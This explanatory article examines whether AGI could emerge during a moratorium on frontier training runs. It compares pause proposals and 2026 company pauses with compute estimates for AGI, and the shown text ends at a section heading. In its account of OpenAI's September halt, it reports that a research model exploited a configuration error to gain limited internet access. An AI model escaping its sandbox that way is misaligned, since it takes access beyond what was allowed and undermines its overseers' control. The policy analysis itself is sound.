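# Could AGI be developed during a moratorium on frontier training runs, and how much compute would it take?

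## What would a moratorium on frontier training runs forbid, and what would it leave open?

A moratorium on frontier training runs would halt the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the largest scale yet used. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model does well on its data or tasks. Governments could impose a moratorium by law or treaty, and companies could agree on one among themselves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at human level across essentially all cognitive work. Supporters of a moratorium mostly hope to delay AGI, or the stronger systems that might follow it, until researchers know how to build them safely.

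The scale of training is convenient to regulate because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. But researchers also improve models by finding methods that get more out of the same chips, and developers keep improving models they have already trained. A moratorium could therefore stop every large training run in the world and still leave some way to AGI open. How much it leaves open depends on its terms, which vary widely between proposals. Of the two proposals with the clearest numbers, one would allow training runs a thousand times larger than the other.

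### How the size of a training run is measured

The standard measure is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that go into training one model. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

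Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Processing the token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change in response takes about four more. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Many newer models are sparse, which means they use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For these models, the calculation includes only the parameters in use.

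FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. One Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI work, can do about 10^15 FLOP/s, and any hardware of the same speed counts as one H100-equivalent. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40 per cent of their top speed, a thousand H100s would do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and could repeat GPT-3's training in about nine days. A law can limit either quantity. A cap on FLOP limits how much training a model may receive, whereas a cap on cluster size limits how quickly the cluster's owner can complete that training. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would take about ninety days.

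Training happens in stages, and a pause can cover one stage and not the rest. The first stage, pre-training, has traditionally taken most of the compute. The model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection. Post-training then makes the model useful. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now run RL at a scale that counts as frontier training in its own right, so a pause limited to pre-training covers less of frontier training than it would have a few years ago.

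Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the computation used to train GPT-3 could instead generate about 900 billion tokens with it. More inference can improve results without changing the model, because a model often does better when it writes out more steps or tries a problem many times. RL consists largely of inference, because the model must generate attempts for a grader to score. Companies also use chips for experiments, in which researchers train small models to test ideas before using them in a large run.

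### Which system a moratorium would have to prevent

Whether a moratorium could work depends partly on what counts as AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI at human level across all cognitive domains, and artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The paper mainly concerns superintelligence, but it calls for the halt to begin before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, because such a system might quickly lead to superintelligence.

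If AGI is defined loosely, for example as competence at most office tasks that a manager could specify in writing, it would take less training to reach, and a cap on training would have to be lower to prevent it. The cap could be higher if AGI had to match the best specialists in every field. It also matters whether the definition limits running costs. Suppose an existing model could equal a human expert on a hard problem, but only after running for a week on thousands of chips. A ban on training would then have come too late to prevent AGI, unless the definition also requires human-level work at something like a human wage.

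The ability that matters most to a moratorium may be narrower than AGI. A system that did AI research well and much else badly could still find training methods that need less computation, which would make a fixed compute cap less restrictive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged in November 2026 that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might soon be able to, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

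### Proposals for a pause, from 2023 to 2025

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

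The letter did not say how to measure a model's power, and it named no amount of compute. If the line is GPT-4's own training compute, it falls somewhere above 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that GPT-4 was the first model past that mark. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general, and they wanted research to continue on making existing systems safer and more accurate. Taken literally, the letter asked laboratories not to produce a model better than GPT-4 but left them free to look for better methods in the meantime.

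Later in 2023, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a rule that inspectors could check. The treaty's main provision is a worldwide ban on developing any AI system with more than an agreed amount of computation, and the parties would negotiate an international agency to enforce it. Because the cap limits computation rather than capability, regulators can apply it before a run starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. But a developer with a better method can stay under the cap and still produce a stronger model than the drafters had in mind.

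In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting each AI system to 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running. The unusual limit on running speed equals the combined top speed of about 100,000 H100s. Ordinary users would never reach it, but it would stop a developer from making up for the training cap by running one system on an ever larger cluster. The training cap is high compared with other proposals. It is a hundred times the 10^25 FLOP that about thirty models had passed by 2025, according to MIRI. Aguirre wants to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but he would let developers go on building AI tools that lack at least one of the three.

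### The draft agreement from MIRI

The draft agreement that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025 is far stricter and more detailed. Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition led by the United States and China that would bring in other states over time and press holdouts to join. They expect the halt to last as long as the danger does, potentially for decades.

The agreement would let anyone carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without approval or monitoring. It would require both for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's account adds a separate prohibition on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. This lower limit matters for existing models, because a treaty can't prevent pre-training that has already happened. Without it, a developer could take a model from before the ban and add almost 10^24 FLOP of RL.

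For a run in the monitored band, the developer would report its code, data and estimated FLOP to a new Coalition Technical Body. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. The body could then ask for data about the model at chosen checkpoints and pause the run if the findings alarmed it. It could also authorise some specialised training, such as for narrow safety or medical purposes.

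The prohibition would cover training runs of a size that developers already carry out. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose parameters OpenAI has released. Neither was at the frontier, but both would have exceeded the 10^24 limit by a factor of four or five. GPT-3, at 3.2 × 10^23, would have fallen in the monitored band. The limit lies between the training compute of GPT-3 and GPT-4, though new models could use better methods and data than those two did. People could keep using existing models.

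Scher and colleagues say they set the threshold so low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and a threshold that turned out too high would do enormous harm. They also concede that models trained with 10^24 FLOP will become more capable as methods improve, and could be much more capable when the agreement takes effect than they were in 2025. The agreement therefore allows the thresholds to change. Its technical body would test new models in secret to check whether the thresholds were still appropriate, and the body's Director-General could change a key threshold in an emergency for up to thirty days without the agreement of the coalition's Executive Council.

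A second set of rules covers hardware. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. At the 40 per cent of top speed assumed earlier, it would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a prohibited run on one such cluster would be very slow. But it would pass 10^22 in only about eighteen days, so the chip limit gives inspectors little help with runs in the monitored band. They would have to rely on developers or someone else to report those runs.

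Inspectors at the monitored facilities would first determine whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Some proposals would build this distinction into the hardware by making chips that can do only inference. RL will make the inspectors' job harder, because much of an RL run looks like ordinary inference until the parameters change.

The agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise raise capabilities under any fixed cap. The restrictions cover training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the computation it needs. They also cover training spread across many sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. Some of this work could continue under review, and some would be illegal to conduct, assist or share. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, industrial automation and self-driving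 cars would remain unrestricted. To enforce these restrictions, states would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that runs in the monitored band used approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique in an approved run would be evidence of forbidden research.

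Their 2025 draft concentrates on preventing training. They acknowledge that if someone had already trained a model able to automate much of AI development, governments would also have to control inference, and by more intrusive means. Amodei has since said that this ability may be near, which suggests that a treaty signed in 2027 might need terms that the draft leaves out.

### What companies paused in 2026

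No government has adopted anything like these terms. But OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work in 2026, and what they stopped shows how much can continue during something called a pause.

OpenAI was the first to pause. In August it announced that it had stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It had found preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. It was also dealing with the aftermath of a July incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, the AI model host. OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold but continued "smaller-scale training and evaluations", according to a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It had also suspended some inference in its research clusters,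 where models could run code or use tools that reach the internet. Sam Altman, the chief executive, accurately described the step as a pause of "some frontier RL training" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

A broader halt followed in September, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it was restarting both RL training and internal inference of its frontier models. The halt affected a wider range of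 activities than most treaty proposals would.

Anthropic chose to delay a different stage, pre-training. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a wait of six weeks or more, mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend) and the security around its parameters. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), written on 3 December, reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pre-training and inference to other projects, including alignment, and that its current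 models remain available.

A halt to pre-training alone has a weakness, because outsiders cannot easily tell it from an ordinary gap between models, and the developer can keep using its chips for other work. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pre-training and be moving its chips to post-training, as it would have done anyway. The commenter offered no evidence, and Amodei's public statement would make it risky for Anthropic to pass off a routine step as a halt.

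Anthropic's other measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for work on the capabilities of future models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. According to Business Standard, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic may lengthen its own. A limit on FLOP would not have this effect, because the wait governs how a model is used after training. The measure is very mild, since human researchers can continue throughout, as can the older models that help them, under the announced terms.

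Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI favours a moratorium. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for speed limits instead. His proposals include a law blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both companies have returned to drawing the line by capability, as the 2023 letter did, and face the same difficulty that nobody has agreed on a measure of how capable is too capable, as Business Standard observed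 in a separate overview of the announcements.

These measures were also taken by single companies, and rivals did not have to match them. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years.

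### Three policies under one name

These proposals and company measures fall into three broad policies, which a debate about "a pause" easily runs together.

| Activity | Ban on new pre-training | Ban on all large training | Ban that includes research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training above the cap | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Large-scale RL on an existing model | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
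| Training below the cap | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with approved methods |
| Running existing models | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, except for restricted research |
| Looking for better algorithms | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |

Anthropic's delay is a small, voluntary example of a ban on new pre-training. The caps proposed by Miotti and Wasil and by Aguirre belong with bans on all large training, although Aguirre would also limit how fast a system runs. MIRI's draft would extend the ban to research. OpenAI's August pause does not fit any column because it stopped large RL runs, and the company did not mention halting pre-training.

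A ban on new pre-training leaves open the most routes to AGI. A company with a strong model could use all its chips for RL on that model. It could also use them for inference, letting the model reason for longer or running many copies at once, and could have those copies do AI research. Its human researchers could test new algorithms in small experiments. Once the ban ended, or if these methods made a frontier-sized run unnecessary, it would have done little more than delay the company.

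A ban on all large training would mainly prevent large-scale RL and the big experiments that show whether a new method still works at full size. Developers could still try to develop AGI under the cap by finding methods that need less computation. They could also make smaller improvements to existing models through modest fine-tuning, better tools and more inference, and use those models to do research. Someone might also find a different kind of learning system that doesn't need a frontier cluster. If enforcement were weak, a group could break the cap by training on many small, unregistered clusters.

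A moratorium that also covers research would outlaw most ways of getting more out of a fixed amount of compute. People could still improve the results of existing models by running them for longer, and they could train new models below the cap with approved methods. Scher and colleagues would at first restrict only certain kinds of machine-learning research, then extend the rules to other approaches if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, so an unfashionable approach might advance for a while before regulators noticed. The remaining routes are illegal or lie in countries that never signed. A state could run a secret project, or a few researchers could pursue a promising idea on sixteen chips or fewer. A regime that depends on finding large clusters would struggle to detect such a small group.

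## How much training compute would AGI need?

Nobody knows how much training compute AGI would need, but researchers have estimated it in several ways. Some compare AI with the human brain, or with the evolution that produced it. Others work out how much training a model would need before its writing could pass for an expert's, or extrapolate from the largest models already built. Their estimates range from about 10^24 to about 10^41 FLOP. The cap in MIRI's draft agreement, 10^24 FLOP, is at the bottom of that range, and Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is near the bottom.

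Most of the estimates assume the algorithms of a particular year, usually 2020. Better methods have since lowered the requirement, so the estimates overstate what a developer would need today. Several are also for transformative AI rather than AGI. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, defines transformative AI as AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. Such a system might still be worse than people at some kinds of work, so it could take less compute than AGI.

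### The speed of the human brain

The brain is the only known system with human-level general intelligence. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated how fast a computer would have to be to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. He consulted more than thirty experts and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s, about the speed of a single H100, is more likely than not enough, given the right software. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

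Carlsmith relied mainly on a count of the signals that pass between brain cells, which he sets out in a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. A neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, and each firing sends a signal through its outgoing synapses:

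signals per second ≈ (10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 firings per second) ≈ 10^13 to 10^15

In a simple model, working out a signal's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thought this range would probably also cover the changes in synapses that make up learning, though he was less sure about that. The brain also has other chemical and electrical signals, but most are slower or less precise, and he guessed that they would add little.

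He compared this range with the results of three other methods. One scales up from software that already does part of the brain's work. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at the ten images a second that people can recognise. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumed that the program would need a hundred times more computation to match human vision fully, and that the task occupies 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, though he calls his guesses for these adjustments "very made-up". Similar calculations based on the retina give 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on how much computation a model of the retina needs.

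Another method uses the brain's power supply of about 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so an ideal computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. The brain may exceed this limit by computing in ways that erase fewer bits, but several of the experts were confident that the true requirement is far lower. The last method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Carlsmith cites rough estimates from this method ranging from 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he did not check them in detail.

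Carlsmith's estimates depend on which biological details matter for thought. One neural-network model of a single neuron needs so much computation that it could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that a computer would also need enough memory and fast enough connections. The true minimum could be lower than any of his estimates, since a better design might do the same work with less computation.

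### A human lifetime of learning

Running a mind and training one are different costs. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to multiply the brain's speed by the time a person takes to learn. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The result equals MIRI's limit, the strictest cap proposed, but it could be anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP across Carlsmith's main range for the brain's speed. If a computer could learn as efficiently as a child, a developer might train AGI without exceeding MIRI's limit.

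No known algorithm learns that efficiently. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, which Cotra estimates is about a hundred lifetimes of experience at human reading speed. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on about ten thousand lifetimes of experience. Outside their own tasks, both systems were much less capable than a human adult. GPT-4 later used more than ten times the compute in Cotra's calculation and still fell short of AGI.

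Children also start with a lot that the sum leaves out. Evolution may have given them an intuitive grasp of faces, language and how objects move, and a brain already organised to learn from few examples. Engineers would have to design an equivalent starting point or use more computation to find one. If Carlsmith is right about the brain, the lifetime figure is roughly enough computation for one very good learner, but we can't tell from it how long people will take to invent another.

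### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra didn't treat 10^24 as her forecast. She built six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly right. Three of them imagine a neural network somewhat larger than the human brain and use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses for each second of human-speed thought. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, roughly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. K × P^α is the number of separate pieces of experience the model must learn from. K and α come from studies of how much more data larger models need, and α is about 0.8.

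H is the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. One that learned only from the success or failure of year-long projects would need a year of simulated experience each time it got feedback. Cotra considered three horizon ranges, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. Each median is about a thousand times the one before, which accounts for most of the difference between the three results.

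| Anchor | What the estimate assumes | Median with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning costs some multiple of what a human brain does by age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback comes within seconds or minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Feedback takes years, but the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
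| Medium-horizon network | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback takes months or years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |

Cotra gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that even the evolution figure would be too small.

The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple sum. Cotra first raised the median a thousandfold, which she admits was somewhat arbitrary, because AI systems need so much more data than people and because human-made devices usually cost far more to manufacture than their natural equivalents. She then ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and partly discounted figures up to 10^27, arguing that companies could already afford runs in much of that range and would have paid for them if they produced something as valuable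 as AGI. She still thought the anchor unlikely, since it requires either a model much smaller than the brain or a sudden, large improvement in learning from limited data.

The genome anchor is based on how little information people inherit. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so evolution may have needed to find only a compact set of instructions for building a brain, without setting each connection separately. But nobody in 2020 knew how to build a powerful network from so few parameters. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with between one and a hundred in ordinary networks. Cotra also applied the anchor to mice, whose genome is about the same size. She calculated that about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, costing some $2.25 million, should have been enough to train a model that could quickly learn new video games. Researchers had tried and failed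 to build such a model, which she considered substantial evidence against the anchor.

For evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since neurons first appeared, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation going on in animals at any moment. She took the typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10^21 alive at once and each performing 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

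Engineers could probably develop AGI with much less compute than evolution used. Natural populations are as large as their habitats allow, which may be far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival depends heavily on luck. AlphaStar plays StarCraft very well, though by Cotra's estimate its whole training run used less computation than evolution performed in a second. However, the estimate of evolution's computation leaves out the compute needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, which could be large.

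Cotra thought the medium-horizon network most likely, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon is that a transformative system might have to learn complex new skills over months, as people do, and that evolution selected for this ability over generations. But what a model learns from short tasks may carry over to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic from short sums can do longer sums without training on each length. Developers can also break a long project into steps and have people judge each one.

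Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most criticisms of the method's details but defends it as useful, mainly for limiting the range of reasonable answers. Cotra estimated a probability of about 80 per cent that the long-horizon figure or less compute would be enough with 2020 algorithms. Someone who distrusts her choice between the anchors might still accept that estimate, but the range below 10^38 is much too wide to use for setting a compute cap.

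### Davidson's requirement for full automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* extends Cotra's work with a model of how AI would speed up its own development. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the FLOP used multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 counts as 10^27. Davidson's median estimate is that AGI would require 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He defines AGI as AI that could readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

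Davidson took this figure mostly from Cotra's anchors, so it isn't independent support for them. He added a guess that AGI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In a summary, Open Philanthropy, the funder that published his report, treats anything from ten to a hundred million times as plausible. With Davidson's central figures, AI would reach the 20 per cent level at about 10^32 FLOP in 2020 terms.

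He also tried a median requirement of 10^31. This made the step from automating 20 per cent of tasks to automating all of them much quicker, with about a 40 per cent chance of it taking less than a year. If the true requirement is that low, governments might have little time after the first widespread automation to agree on a moratorium before AGI is developed.

### Epoch's Direct Approach

Epoch's method, which doesn't rely on biology, estimates how much training a language model would need before an expert could no longer tell its work from a person's. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) assume that a model whose scientific papers pass for real ones must be about as good at science as the people who write real ones.

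They begin with a scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs. It relates a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, to its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because human writing is never completely predictable. The difference between a model's loss and E is the average amount of evidence in each token that could help an ideal judge tell the model's text from a person's. As a model improves, the judge has to read more before becoming confident:

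tokens read ≈ slowdown × evidence needed ÷ (loss − E)

The slowdown accounts for clues that human judges miss but an ideal judge would use. Barnett and Besiroglu choose the length of text that must pass inspection, find the loss this requires, and then find the combination of N and D that achieves it with the least compute. Training compute is 6 × N × D, the same rule of thumb that gives GPT-3's total.

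Epoch AI polled its own staff for its main inputs. For the length of text, they gave an 80 per cent interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based on the length of a scientific paper. For the slowdown, they gave a median of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. If the judge must be 90 per cent sure, the middle values give an estimate of roughly 5 × 10^34 FLOP of training compute.

That figure is extremely sensitive to the guesses behind it. With Epoch's values for α and β, 0.34 and 0.28, the compute rises as about the 6.5th power of the number of tokens for which the model must be convincing. Doubling that length takes about 90 times the compute, and increasing it tenfold takes about three million times. The staff's range for the slowdown alone changes the answer by a factor of almost four billion. Epoch calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input, since nobody has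 reliable data on it. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest measuring it by showing volunteers a text one word at a time until they are 90 per cent sure whether a person wrote it.

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* presents its result as an upper bound because a model can be competent without resembling a person. A Go program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose, and training it to imitate human games perfectly would be harder and less useful. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which introduced the method, makes the same point about language models. It does not predict that anyone will build transformative AI by exact imitation. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, thought the paper should have made it clearer that its result is an upper bound. He described the result as a forecast of an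 upper bound that holds only if the scaling laws continue.

Epoch calls the bound "soft". The scaling law would have to hold for runs about a hundred million times larger than the largest known today, and a paper might fool a judge without containing good science. Epoch thinks the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if language models remain the dominant kind of AI. It therefore adjusts every estimate towards 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest run when it built the model in 2023. The adjustment multiplies the gap, measured in powers of ten, by five-sevenths, so an estimate of 5 × 10^34 FLOP becomes about 10^32. The choice of five-sevenths is a judgement, and a slightly different fraction would change the answer tenfold.

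### What the largest existing models show

Later models give some evidence about these older estimates. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in 2025), used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though this figure could easily be off by a factor of about two. That estimate is about 1,500 times the compute used to train GPT-3, 500 times MIRI's cap and half of Aguirre's. No reliable figure is public for the closed models of 2026, so the largest run to date may be bigger.

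Comparing Grok 4's training compute with figures from 2020 requires adjusting for better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, cites a review by John Crox that puts the improvement at about threefold a year. Over five years, that rate reduces the compute needed for the same result by a factor of about 240, so training Grok 4 with 2020 algorithms would have taken roughly 10^29 FLOP. The conversion is crude because methods improve faster for some abilities than for others.

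The lifetime anchor now looks too low. Grok 4 used 500 times the simple estimate of 10^24 FLOP. After the adjustment, its training compute was also about ten times Cotra's more cautious median of 10^28 FLOP, yet it could not do all the cognitive work that people do. Cotra's distribution for this anchor has a long tail of higher values, so this result doesn't rule the anchor out. But reaching AGI with a lifetime's worth of computation would require a much better algorithm.

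The highest figures look too high, although the evidence is less direct. According to Astral Codex Ten, measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, showed that by early 2026 models could do many tasks that take people hours and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. Developers had trained those models largely on next-word prediction, which gives immediate feedback, and on reinforcement learning tasks far shorter than a year. If useful long-term work required feedback over months or years, as the long-horizon anchor assumes, models at this scale should have struggled much more. The evolution anchor has the same problem, and its estimate is a thousand times higher than the long-horizon anchor's.

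Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, rules out the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, because models can already do tasks of that length and AGI has not arrived. This confuses the length of a task with the length of experience needed to learn it. Cotra's short-horizon estimate allows for skills learned from quick feedback to carry over to longer work, as they seem to in newer models. The estimate's median of 10^31 FLOP is also about a hundred times Grok 4's adjusted compute, so the absence of AGI so far is no evidence against it. The short-horizon figure looks more plausible than it did in 2020, although many of METR's tasks are in software, where success is unusually easy to check.

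Davidson's estimate of 10^36 FLOP is probably also too high, but this depends on how much work present systems can do. Under his central assumptions, automating a fifth of cognitive tasks would take about 10^32 FLOP, a thousand times Grok 4's adjusted figure. If today's models could readily do that fifth, either his requirement would be too high or the gap between partial and full automation would be larger than he thought. Nobody has established that they can, and a model that does well on tests can still be hard to put to work in a company.

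Cotra's central forecast for transformative AI was in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten now describes as implausible, mainly because she underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. When Crox put newer growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave AGI in about 2030. The date moved earlier because the model reached the compute requirement sooner, so the change can't show that the requirement itself was wrong.

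### How close is AGI to the present scale?

A more direct estimate multiplies the training compute of the largest existing model, Grok 4, by the factor still needed to reach AGI. Suppose Grok 4 could readily do a fifth of cognitive work. Davidson's central estimate of that factor would then put AGI at about 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2025 algorithms. His full range runs from 5 × 10^27, only five times Aguirre's cap, to 5 × 10^34. The assumption about Grok 4 could be wrong, and more training of the same kind might not close the gap at all.

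People who think AGI would need little more than the present scale of training can point to steady progress. Astral Codex Ten says that scaling laws have mostly held since 2020 and that the gains so far required no new paradigm. It adds that the length of tasks AI could complete began to rise faster around 2024, when developers found ways to let models reason for longer before answering. That improvement depended partly on extra computation while the model is being used, so a model's training compute now understates what it can do. Amodei's view that models may soon be able to build their successors also suggests that little more scale is needed, at least for AI research.

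A forecast that AGI will arrive soon doesn't necessarily mean that it will take little more compute than today's largest training runs. By Crox's figures, effective compute has been growing more than tenfold a year. If that continued for four years, the largest run would have over 10,000 times as much effective compute as now. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 because the trend will continue may expect it to take far more effective compute than a present-day run. A moratorium would stop the part of the growth that comes from larger runs, so that person could consistently expect it to delay AGI for a long time.

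The opposing view is that present methods won't produce AGI at any scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, objected to Cotra's approach partly because he expected a new paradigm to make the calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten compares this to flight, since people could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900, and gradual gains in efficiency don't describe that change well. Cotra also allowed that current training methods, which adjust a model in small steps, might never find an efficient general learner even if the model were large enough to contain one. The scaling law behind the Direct Approach offers this view some support, because each further improvement in imitating people takes a much larger increase in compute.

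So far, the evidence favours scale. Astral Codex Ten finds that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared by February 2026, while larger models and better training kept producing gains. Those gains cannot show that the same methods will reach human level at everything. For instance, a model that does every day-long task well might still be unable to learn a new job over several months.

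If AGI needs only slightly more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP with current methods, a 10^27 cap on training compute could permit it almost at once, whereas a 10^24 cap would prevent it until methods became at least 500 times more efficient. If AGI needs a new idea, present training runs are a poor guide to how much compute it would take. Researchers might never find that idea, or it might lead to a system that learns as efficiently as a person and needs no more than 10^24 FLOP.

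## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

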